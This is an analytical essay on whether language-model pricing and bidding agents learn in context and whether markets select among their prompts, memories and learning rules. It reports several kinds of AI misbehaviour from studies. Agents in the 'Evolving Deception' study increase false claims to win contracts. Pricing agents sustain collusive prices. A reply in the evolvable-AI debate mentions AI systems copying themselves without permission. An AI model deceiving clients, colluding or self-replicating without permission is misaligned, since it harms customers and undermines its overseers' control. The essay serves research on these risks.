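Suppose two shops sell a product that costs them €2 a unit, and set their prices in whole euros. The cheaper shop sells ten units a day, or each sells five if their prices are equal. Over three days, the rival charges €5, €5 and €7, while our shop charges €6, €4 and €4 and earns €0, €20 and €20, for a total of €40. Charging €4 every day would have earned €60, and no other single price would have earned more. Our shop's regret is the difference, €20. Park, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the regret of language models in online learning and games in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*

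The measure takes the rival's prices as given. If our shop had charged €4 from the first day, the rival might have cut its own price, and our shop would then have earned less than 60.

### Four contests over 2,000 periods

Bichler and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash in a market where two firms sell the same product and all customers buy from the cheaper one. In the figures shown to the model, each unit costs the firm €2.00, and the firm can choose from 21 prices, from €2.00 to €7.20 in steps of 26 cents. Customers buy 1,000 units per period, and the firms share the sales if they charge the same price.

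Competition between well-informed sellers should bring the price down to €2.52 or less. If both charge €2.78, each sells 500 units and earns €390, but either could earn €520 by cutting its price to €2.52. Once both charge €2.52, each earns €260, and neither gains by cutting further because it would still earn €260.

We call the first agent the *summary seller*. Every 25 periods, the model receives a table with one row for each price, showing how often the seller charged that price in the last 75 periods, its average sales and profit at that price, and whether the profit was rising or falling. The model also gets its own notes and the probabilities it chose last time, but never the rival's price. It replies with new notes and a probability for each of the 21 prices, and an ordinary program draws the next 25 prices from those probabilities. The model makes only 80 decisions in 2,000 periods.

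Its opponents were four standard learning programs that also received only their own results. Exp3 is a version of multiplicative weights for a seller that learns only how much the price it charged earned. BM-RM combines several such learners to reduce a stricter kind of regret. UCB favours prices that have earned well or that it has rarely tried, and PPO is a widely used reinforcement learning method that adjusts a neural network. Each contest had ten runs.

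The summary seller earned 71 to 72% of the two firms' combined profit against each of its four rivals, mainly by undercutting them. In the last tenth of the runs, it charged less than its rival in 57 to 60% of periods and more in 28 to 38%. Its regret was also lower than its rivals', by an average of 6.5% of a monopolist's profit per period.

One reason is that the other programs were still far from settled. In a separate experiment without language models, Bichler and colleagues let standard learners compete for 10 million periods. Bandit learners needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle near the competitive price, with a median of 640,000 in markets without a better-informed learner. If sellers set a price every 15 minutes, 640,000 periods take 18 years, while the 2,000 periods of the contests take three weeks. A firm that reviewed its agents every month or quarter would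 see only the stage when the language model has the advantage.

The programs' random pricing and the way their settings were chosen may also have contributed to the result. Exp3 chose 30% of its prices at random throughout the contest and BM-RM chose half, and most of these random prices were easy to undercut. In the learner-only experiment, by contrast, exploration faded over time. The researchers had picked the 30% and 50% rates in earlier runs in which each program played against itself, mainly for low regret and stable play. They picked the summary seller's harness in the same way, so neither side was tuned to its opponent.

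Part of the summary seller's profit also comes from the general knowledge, already in its weights, that if no one buys at €4.08, no one would have bought at €4.34 either. Exp3, BM-RM and UCB treat every price as a separate arm, so they have to learn this one price at a time. A programmer could have built the same knowledge into a simpler learner.

The profit figures leave out the cost of calling the model. Demand and costs never changed, and neither firm had stock to manage or a second product to sell. The contests therefore did not test whether the summary seller would keep its advantage in a shop where last month's results may no longer apply.

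### Rivals that can evaluate every price

Bichler and colleagues also tested an agent we call the *log seller*. Like the second headphone shop, it had a full log, visible rival prices and saved notes. Some of its opponents were *full-information* learners, which use the rival's price to calculate what each of the 21 prices would have earned. Each result comes from a single run.

| Rival | Periods | Log seller's share of combined profit | Log seller's profit, as a share of monopoly profit |
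|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 300 | 63% | 20% |
| PPO | 230 | 66% | 25% |
| Regret matching (full information) | 300 | 75% | 12% |
| Weighted fictitious play (full information) | 100 | 46% | 10% |
| Coin betting (full information) | 300 | 29% | 16% |
| Up one step after a sale, down one step otherwise | 100 | 50% | 45% |

Coin betting, a method that needs no preset learning rate, stayed one or two steps below the log seller's high prices for about 200 periods. The log seller then gave up its high price, and both sellers' prices fell to about €3.80. Coin betting took 71% of the profit over the whole run. Weighted fictitious play, which chooses the best reply to a weighted average of the rival's recent behaviour, also finished ahead. The log seller's share was about 35% over the last 40 periods of that run.

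The language model thus seems to lose most of its advantage when its opponent knows what every price would have earned. But the summary seller did not play against any of these full-information learners, so we can't tell whether it would have lost to them too.

The last two columns would lead to different decisions about which agent to keep. Against regret matching, the log seller took three quarters of the profit, but at such low prices that it earned less than when it lost to coin betting. Against the simple up-and-down rule, it took only half the profit but earned the most. It matched the rule's price from the third period, and because a tie counts as a sale, the rule kept raising its price until both sellers reached €7.20 in period 21. A retailer that compares agents across products by profit would keep the log seller that faced this rule, even though it never beat its rival.

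### A formula for the summary seller

Bichler and colleagues next looked for a simple formula that would reproduce the summary seller's decisions. They call the result *downward-biased belief search*. It gives each price a score:

score = recent profit − 0.018 × recent failure − 0.096 × steps above the usual price

*Recent profit* is a running average. After each period, the rule updates the average for the price that the seller charged:

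new average = 0.82 × latest profit + 0.18 × old average

This has the same form as the Q-learning shop's update, but without the term for future profit. The learning rate is 0.82, compared with 0.15 in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, so the latest result counts for much more. Profit is measured as a fraction of what a monopolist would earn, so selling to the whole market at €3.56, six steps above cost, counts as 0.30. Each further step up in price adds 0.05.

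*Recent failure* is a similar average of periods without a sale. Its weight in the fitted formula is close to zero, possibly because a failed price already loses most of its score through the first term. For example, a recent profit of 0.30 drops to 0.05 after one period without sales.

The third term biases the rule against raising prices. The *usual price* is the one the seller charged most often in the last 25 periods. Each step above it lowers the score by 0.096, almost twice what a step can add in profit. Lower prices carry no such penalty. Suppose the usual price is €3.56 and has always sold, for a score of 0.30. If €4.08 has always sold too, its recent profit is 0.40, but it is two steps higher and scores only 0.21.

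The rule then turns scores into probabilities, much as multiplicative weights does. Each price gets a weight of e^(score/0.049), so €3.56 gets between six and seven times the weight of €4.08. To test higher prices, the rule also spreads 18% of the probability evenly over the four prices just above the usual one.

The last ingredient is *inertia*. The rule gives 55 to 60% of the final probability to the prices the seller has charged recently, in proportion to how often and how recently it charged them. The rest follows the scores, so a good result can change a price's score at once while the seller's behaviour changes more slowly.

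The researchers checked the formula on 70 recorded runs, ten in each of seven match-ups. The opponents were the four standard learners, a second version of UCB, a seller that always charged its cost, and another summary seller. The researchers fitted one set of numbers to nine runs from every match-up, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each run had been used for testing. All ten fits gave the same numbers, except for the inertia, which varied slightly.

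In one test, the formula received the history that the model had seen and predicted the model's next set of probabilities. The model's average price moved by less than one step in 78% of decisions, so a forecast of no change did well. Its average error was the same as the formula's, 4.9% of the price range. When the price moved by a step or more, the formula did modestly better, with an error of 10.7% compared with 12.1% for the no-change forecast.

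In the other test, the formula took the model's place and played a full contest against the same opponent. This is more demanding because errors can build up. The formula's average price at the end differed from the model's by about 40 cents, or one and a half steps. For the other simple rules the researchers tried, the difference ranged from 66 cents to €1.48. Inertia accounted for much of the formula's closer match. An earlier version without it undercut the standard learners in 81% of late periods, compared with 59% for the model. The researchers added inertia after noticing this, although they set its size using only the one-step predictions in the fitting runs.

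This is direct evidence that a frozen model in a fixed harness can follow a learning rule that we can write down. But every test run involved a type of opponent that also appeared in the fitting runs, and the evidence does not show that the formula would predict the model's prices against a new kind of rival or in another market. Bichler and colleagues present the formula as a stand-in for the model's behaviour, not as a description of the computation inside the model.

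The summary seller passes our first test for learning, because its next prices depend on its past results. The second test compares an agent with the same agent without its history, and the contests did not include that comparison. But the seller did show signs of improvement. Before it had any results, the model spread its probabilities broadly around the middle of the price range. Within a few hundred periods, its median price had dropped below each learner's, and it stayed there.

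The formula can also do badly. Suppose a rival charges €6.94 for a while and then €7.20 forever. Bichler and colleagues prove that a version of the formula whose randomness fades may settle permanently on €6.68, although €6.94 would now earn more in every period. Its regret then grows without limit. Exp3's regret per period provably vanishes if it is tuned correctly, yet it earned far less over 2,000 periods. If firms choose agents after a few weeks, they may favour a learning rule that starts well over one with a better long-run guarantee.

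### The same model in different harnesses

Bichler and colleagues changed parts of the harness one at a time to find out which ones matter. In each run, two copies of Gemini 3 Flash sold slightly different products, so a small price cut attracted some customers but not all. In the price index below, 0 is the one-shot equilibrium price and 1 is the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit. Each figure is an average of five runs.

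| What the model sees of the past | Rival's price shown | Rival's price hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A log of every period | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| A summary for each price | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The weights were the same in all four cases. The figure for the log without the rival's price is the least certain, because its five runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93. Having the model give probabilities instead of a single price had much less effect, with an index of 1.07 when it saw the full log. Shortening the log to five periods did not bring prices down either, so how a harness organises the history seems to matter more than the history's length.

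The harness also affected how long the sellers kept adapting. Sellers that saw the full log and the rival's price repeated their previous price in 92% of their last 50 decisions, compared with 55% for sellers that saw the summary and not the rival's price. A firm could therefore run two agents on the same model and have one almost stop changing its prices while the other kept trying new ones.

The notes changed along with the prices. At least 96% of them discussed the rival, for example how it might react to a price cut, when agents had the full log and visible prices, compared with no more than 6% under summaries and hidden prices. Such notes may not reflect how the model arrived at its price, but an experiment by Fish and colleagues suggests that the notes affect later prices. Fish and colleagues returned finished simulations to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with text that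 expressed concern about a price war, and ran the simulations again from there. The agent then charged significantly more (described in Garra, 2026, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*).

The formula describes only the summary seller. It doesn't account for the log seller's habit of holding a high price to influence its rival, so we know the rule changes with the harness, but we don't have a formula for each version.

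Bichler and colleagues also had sellers with different harnesses compete, again in the market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. A log seller faced a version of the summary seller that made a decision every period and could see its rival's prices. Both moved to the top of the price range after about 45 periods. In the last 100 periods, the log seller always charged €7.20. The summary seller matched that price in two thirds of those periods, undercut it by one step in the rest, and took 66% of the profit.

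The advantage did not hold in every run. When two of these summary sellers faced one log seller, prices fell almost to the competitive level and the log seller took 89% of the remaining profit. In another match-up, both agents set a single price every period, but one read the full log and the other read a summary. The agent with the summary took 86% of the profit when both could see their rival's prices, but the agent with the log took 75% when the other could not see its prices. Each result comes from a single run of 300 periods, so luck may explain some of the differences.

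A harness that wins against other programs may do badly once many sellers use it. Late in its contests, the original summary seller earned between 12 and 20% of monopoly profit, depending on the opponent. Two summary sellers competing with each other drove the price down to €2.26 and each earned about 2.5% of monopoly profit. Two log sellers kept prices around €6.44 and earned about 42% each on average. If retailers adopted the summary seller because it beat their old software, they would increasingly face copies of it and lose most of the profit that had made it attractive.

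### Different models in the same harness

Variation could also come from the models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four cheap models, each set to its lowest available reasoning level. Each seller had the same prompt, a table of the last 20 periods, and two short notes from the previous period. Four sellers competed for 200 periods in a market with slightly different products, where the one-shot equilibrium price was 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price was 2.05. Lee tested every possible group made up of four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of all four models, with 20 runs per group.

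The models adjusted their prices in different ways, and three of the four changed much less after the first 30 periods.

| Model | Periods with a price change, early / late | Cut its price after a rival newly undercut it, early / late | Average price cut for a 10-cent gap to the cheapest rival, early / late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50% / 8% | 51% / 22% | 4.1 / 0.5 cents |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27% / 3% | 54% / 18% | 1.2 / 0.2 cents |
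| GPT-5 nano | 40% / 23% | 23% / 30% | 0.7 / 0.5 cents |
| DeepSeek Flash | 77% / 27% | 63% / 31% | 3.5 / 1.4 cents |

These differences came with large differences in profit. On the profit-based collusion index, markets with four copies of one model averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's score was low because its sellers priced too high, not because they competed harder than the others. Their prices drifted to an average of 2.62, so far above the monopoly price that many customers bought nothing.

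In markets with two copies each of two models, the order changed. DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. Gemini started with the highest price and helped keep prices high, while the model it was paired with charged slightly less and sold more. For example, when Gemini competed with DeepSeek, Gemini's average price was 1.85 and DeepSeek's was 1.79. That six-cent difference put DeepSeek's index at 0.87 and Gemini's at 0.59. The gap persisted because Gemini rarely responded to price cuts late in the run.

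If the two firms using Gemini noticed this and switched to DeepSeek, all four firms would be in a market with an average index of 0.24. Selection within a market and comparison between markets would therefore favour different models.

It is less clear that the models differ in how they learn. Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. They set these prices before they had any history, so the difference is in their policies. Lee attributes much of the difference in market prices to where each model starts and where its early price cuts stop. A tendency to respond to a rival's price cut can also be part of a fixed policy, as in tit-for-tat.

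The change over time is better evidence that the models adapt differently. Gemini responded about eight times as strongly to a price gap in the first 30 periods as it did later, while GPT's response hardly changed. But the later markets were calmer, and the gaps may have meant something different. Bichler and colleagues fitted a learning rule to one model, but Lee did not fit one to each model, so we cannot compare numbers such as the 0.82 learning rate across models.

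A model can adapt less over time without having found a good price. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller ended up at its opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. Under the demand formula Lee used, a seller that cut its price to 2.05 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned more than 13 times as much profit. The sellers' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. GPT-4 similarly failed to explore when it committed early to the worse arm in a bandit task.

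Results also depended on the model in two other comparisons. Garra repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1 in place of GPT-4. With the prompt that had produced the highest prices, 76% of the 21 runs ended above the equilibrium price, but only about 5% of the runs ended above the monopoly price. Many of the original GPT-4 runs had come close to monopoly profit. Bichler and colleagues reran the match-up between the summary seller and the log seller with GPT-5.6 Terra in place of Gemini 3 Flash, on which the summary seller had taken 86% of the profit. The two sellers split the profit equally when the new model ran without reasoning, and the log seller took 96% when it ran with medium reasoning.

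Lee expects the ranking of the four models to change as new versions appear, and larger models or other prompts could give a different ranking now. Results also varied between runs with identical settings. Lee ran each combination ten times on each of two consecutive days in September 2026. In markets with two Gemini and two GPT sellers, the average index was 0.05 on the first day and 0.65 on the second. This was the largest difference among the 11 combinations, and Lee cannot rule out that a provider changed a model overnight. A retailer that reviews its agents after one quarter has only a single run of each to judge them by.

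## Experiments with selection among frozen language-model agents

Pilgrim and colleagues simulated a market in which agents sell answers to arithmetic problems, and they shut down the losers and copied the winners. The contests between language-model sellers included neither step.

### A market that selects prompts

Each run started with 20 agents, all on the same frozen model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. The *accuracy market* fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The *token market* had no fines and instead charged agents 1 unit for every token they wrote.

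An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. Claude then wrote a system prompt for the agent's replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five top earners "with variation". The experimenters told neither the agents nor the rewriting model how the market paid. They ran each market ten times and did ten more runs of the neutral control, which removed and copied agents at random.

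In the accuracy market, an agent that is right with probability a earns on average

100 − 500 × (1 − a)

per round, so it has to be right 80% of the time to break even. The first agents were right 37% of the time and lost about 215 a round, which would bankrupt a typical agent in round five. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. The first agents used 309 and lost about 209 a round.

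| | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding prompts with descendants at the end, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral control | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 |

Accuracy also rose in the neutral control, where success did not affect selection. This rise was not statistically significant across ten runs after correction for the paper's 12 tests (p = 0.117), but Pilgrim and colleagues cannot rule out that Claude tends to make prompts more careful whenever it rewrites them. Comparing the final rounds is therefore safer. Accuracy ended significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the control, but token use did not. The control replaced two agents a round, compared with 0.74 in the accuracy market, so its prompts were rewritten more and the comparison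 may understate the effect of selection. In the token market, selection lowered accuracy even though rewriting, if anything, raised it.

The token market did not penalize correct answers, yet accuracy collapsed. The experimenters had switched off the model's extended thinking, so it could only work through a problem in the text of its answer. Prompts that survived in the token market contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", and an agent that obeyed them had to guess. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use were strongly correlated (0.82). The correlation was almost as high in the neutral control (0.78), so it comes from the model and not from selection. When two traits are correlated like this, a market that rewards one also changes the other.

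The agents had no memory and received no feedback, so selection could act only on fixed policies, not on learning rules. A prompt instructing an agent to try another method after a wrong answer would have had no effect, because the agent received no signal that its answer was wrong.

The population as a whole adapted to its results, much as a market can when all its bettors hold fixed beliefs. Its learning rule consisted of the bankruptcy limit, the choice among the top five and Claude's rewriting. The experimenters set this rule and kept it the same in every run of a market, so the experiment could not select a better one.

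Pilgrim and colleagues kept the market simple to rule out strategy and collusion. The agents did not trade with each other or compete on price, and the researchers compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. They adjusted the number of agents, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction in a pilot. The experiment shows that paying agents by results can be enough to select among prompts, but not how often firms replace and copy their prompts in this way.

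### Strategies passed between generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which the newcomers had information about how their predecessors had done. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents met more than once. Donors could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round, how much the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

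Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy before the first of 12 rounds. After the last round, the six agents with the most resources stayed, and six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models. All the agents in a run used the same model.

Average resources grew substantially in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. First-generation agents in those runs gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the two runs where cooperation did not develop. Resources declined in all five runs with GPT-4o. They rose and then fell sharply in several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

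Most of the strategies the newcomers read were fixed policies that use history, like tit-for-tat. One tenth-generation Claude strategy, for example, starts by giving 62% and then bases each donation on a weighted average of the donations it can see. It doesn't take into account whether giving has paid off.

Another tenth-generation strategy comes closer to a learning rule. It includes an instruction to raise or lower the agent's minimum and maximum donation every ten rounds, depending on how generous recipients have been. A newcomer could inherit this instruction, but an agent could hardly follow it, because the prompt for each decision contained no record of the agent's earlier recipients. If the instruction survived, it was probably because the rest of the strategy did well.

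Newcomers did learn between generations, by reading which strategies had scored well. But they all used the same model and prompt to turn those scores into a new strategy, so no agent could gain an advantage by being better at learning.

Claude newcomers often gave more than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and GPT-4o newcomers often gave less. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that this bias could explain part of the trends in cooperation without any selection. There are also signs of selection, since the more generous agents survived in six generations of the best Claude run but in only two of the best GPT-4o run. A neutral control like the one Pilgrim and colleagues used, with six agents removed at random after each game, would help separate the two explanations.

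The results also don't show which model would spread if firms could choose. A population of Claude agents ended up richer than a population of GPT-4o agents, but a single Claude agent among GPT-4o agents might give a lot and get little back.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, let agents revise their own instructions. Their agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Two bidders have private profiles that list their real abilities, costs and deadlines, and a client chooses between them based only on what they claim. After a session, the agent reviews what happened and rewrites its instructions:

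new instructions = update(old instructions, reflect(record of the session, g))

Here g is a steering goal, which could be neutral, favour honesty or favour deception. The weights stay fixed throughout.

When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after one rewrite, and Qwen3-Max's rose from 8% to 44%. The share of GPT-5's turns containing false claims rose from 64% to 78%. The agents seem to have learned from their sessions, but the rewrites under all three steering goals used the session record, so we can't tell how much of the improvement would have come from rewriting the instructions without it. The neutral control in the arithmetic market suggests it could be a lot.

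Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. Testing this would have required a population of mostly deceptive agents and a few honest ones that could spread if they did better. But the researchers did not remove or copy any agents, and each agent rewrote its instructions only once.

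The steering goal g is more useful for our question. Two agents with the same model, instructions and session record will write different new instructions if their goals differ, and a firm can copy the goal as a line of text. The goal is therefore a learning disposition, and the experiment shows that it affects results. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract with the honesty goal, and Kimi K2 won 90% with the deception goal. An auditing model found more than five false claims per session from both Gemini and Kimi under the honesty goal, compared with about 3.7 under the neutral goal, so the honesty goal did not make agents honest.

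The goals also affected how well the new instructions worked in other scenarios. Ying and colleagues tested instructions that agents had developed in one scenario in nine others. Qwen won all of these with the instructions it had written under the deception goal, and 67% with those it had written under the honesty goal. A firm that copied its best bidder to new clients might therefore spread the deception goal, even if both goals did equally well with the first client. But GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor in every scenario, so the instructions may partly have exploited what persuades GPT-4o.

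### The missing experiment

Pilgrim and colleagues selected among agents that did not learn. Ying and colleagues let their agents learn but did not select among them. With a few changes, the arithmetic market could include both selection and learning.

Each agent's prompt would have two parts. The first would explain the task and be the same for every agent. The second would give rules for responding to results, and these would vary. One agent might have to change its method after any loss, another only after three losses in a row, and a third might have to keep the method it started with. After each round, the harness would show the agent its profit and let it save a note for the next round. Newcomers would inherit a slightly altered second part but no notes. If one version spread, it would be because of how it made agents learn, since newcomers could not inherit a method that an ancestor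 had found.

The payment rule would also have to change during the run, because otherwise a fixed instruction to work carefully, or to answer briefly, would be enough. Suppose the market switches between the accuracy rule and the token rule every five rounds. We can use the final averages from the original experiment to estimate what a careful agent (94% correct, 443 tokens) and a terse one (10% correct, 160 tokens) would earn. The learner in the table switches between the careful and terse styles after its first bad round under a new rule.

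| | Profit per round, accuracy rule | Profit per round, token rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | +70 | −343 | −137 |
| Always terse | −350 | −60 | −205 |
| Learner | −14 | −117 | −65 |

The learner does best, but only if each rule lasts at least three rounds. If the rule changed every two rounds, the careful agent would do better. All three agents lose money on average, so the experimenters would have to pay more per answer to keep any of them in business. Raising the pay would not affect the differences between them.

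The starting balance matters too. Under the original accuracy rule, a wrong answer costs 400 after payment, so an agent that gets its first three answers wrong is bankrupt. An agent that changes its method only after three losses would never get to use what it learned from such a start. With a larger balance, the same agent might survive and do well.

The experiment would need two controls. The first would remove and copy agents at random, because a learning instruction can spread by luck. In the original neutral control, only about a third of the 20 founding prompts still had descendants after 25 rounds. The second would use the same prompts and payments but delete every agent's notes and results after each round. If the instruction to change after any loss spread only among agents that kept their notes, learning would be the likely reason. If it spread in both versions, the cause would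 be something else, such as wording that produces shorter answers.

Another version could also let newcomers inherit their parents' notes. An agent that never changes its method might then do well because its parent had already found a good one, which could weaken selection for learning. But inherited notes could also help a learner if they recorded which method suits which payment rule.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

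Biologists and philosophers have argued about whether AI systems in use already meet the conditions for selection. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution might soon emerge. Their definition includes systems whose learning rules can evolve. They distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which people control copying and decide what counts as success, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

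The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in the same journal that they had overstated how close this was. In *What Does AI Want?*, he says that a deployed language model's future spread does not depend on how successfully it deceives anyone. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that struggle to survive.

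Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission, but concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". They also argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that breeders may not understand what they are selecting, but says this was true of dog breeding for thousands of years.

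The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what competition can select. Both accept that people currently decide which systems to keep and copy, and that is still selection. Boudry is right about a model's weights during a session, because a shop's good week does not produce more copies of the weights. But his point does not apply to everything around the model. If the shop copies the prompts of its most profitable agents, how widely a prompt spreads depends on its success. Drexler's list also includes training procedures, which are learning rules that the developer runs.

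The token market supports part of the reply to Boudry. The experimenters controlled the payments and the copying, yet they still ended up with agents that were wrong 90% of the time. Anyone who checked a few answers would have noticed this, however, and Müller and colleagues are more worried about failures that testing does not reveal. The experimenters did not look for those.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose to settle such questions case by case, by checking a system for five properties: (1) it can create new instances of itself; (2) its prompts, memories, adapters or policies persist and can be inherited; (3) something varies them; (4) rewards or market performance select among them; and (5) it can act on its environment through tools such as browsers and cloud services. When the retailer copies its best pricing agent each quarter, its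 system has at least the second and fourth properties, and the third if someone edits the copies. It lacks the first as long as a manager makes the copies.

Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memory states, adapters and settings. Researchers could combine these records with data on each agent's profits to test for selection in real firms, as Pilgrim and colleagues could in their simulation.

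### Four things that could be selected

The conditions for selection apply to each trait separately, because agents can have heritable differences in one trait and be identical in another.

| What might spread | Do competing agents differ in it? | Do copies keep it? | Does profit depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes, if firms or teams write different ones | Yes, if the firm copies the text | Yes, in the arithmetic market |
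| Memory | Yes, unless the agents share a store | Only if the firm copies the files, and the copy then adds its own notes | Probably, where old lessons still apply |
| In-context learning rule in a model's weights | Only if they run on different models | Yes, while the copy stays on the same model | Plausible, but not yet separated from other differences between models |
| Developer's update procedure | Only if their developers differ | Partly, because developers revise it | Yes in theory, with little evidence from markets |

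Prompts meet the conditions most easily, because they take little effort to vary and copy, and a firm can compare many of them at once. They can also carry a learning disposition, as Ying and colleagues' steering goals do. But that disposition matters only if the agent can see its results through the harness and runs long enough to use them.

Memory is less stable. Two agents with the same notes on Monday may have different notes by Friday, and if the notes change completely before the next review of profits, a copy will no longer resemble its original by then. Prompts can be unstable too. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run. In such a system, the revision procedure may last longer than anything it produces, which would make the procedure the better candidate for selection.

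The learning rule in a model's weights is easy to copy but hard to vary. Suppose seven shops rent model A and three rent model B. Competition among the seven can favour one prompt over another, but all seven share the learning rule in A's weights. That rule becomes more or less common only when shops switch between A and B. If A is closed, as the models in many production agents are, only its developer can alter the rule, and a new release may change it for all seven shops at once.

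A succession of models is also weak evidence that a learning rule has been inherited. Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks, who argues that AI already meets Lewontin's conditions, treats GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as a line of descent. But a new model can resemble its predecessor in many ways and still respond differently to the same log of past sales.

### When a learning rule spreads for other reasons

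Shops may choose a model because it is cheap, fast or good at writing product descriptions. Its learning rule then spreads with it, whether or not the rule is any good. Suppose model A learns more from its sales log than model B and so earns a shop €30 more a month, but costs €40 more a month to run. Shops that copy their most profitable competitor will switch to B and get the worse learning rule with it.

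This effect can be strong when selection is strict. In eight of the token market's ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founding prompt, so any harmless quirk of that prompt could have spread to the whole population. Among language models, learning may also be less closely linked to other qualities than accuracy is to token use. Developers can cut a model's price without changing how it learns, and shops might then switch back, again for reasons unrelated to learning.

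A shop or researcher could test whether a model's learning rule explains its success by running each model with and without its past results in the prompt. Suppose model A earns €500 a month and model B earns €460. If A drops to €430 without its past results while B stays at €460, A's lead depended on learning from them. If both earn €50 less, A's lead has another cause. The rivals' current prices should stay in the prompt, because even a fixed policy needs them.
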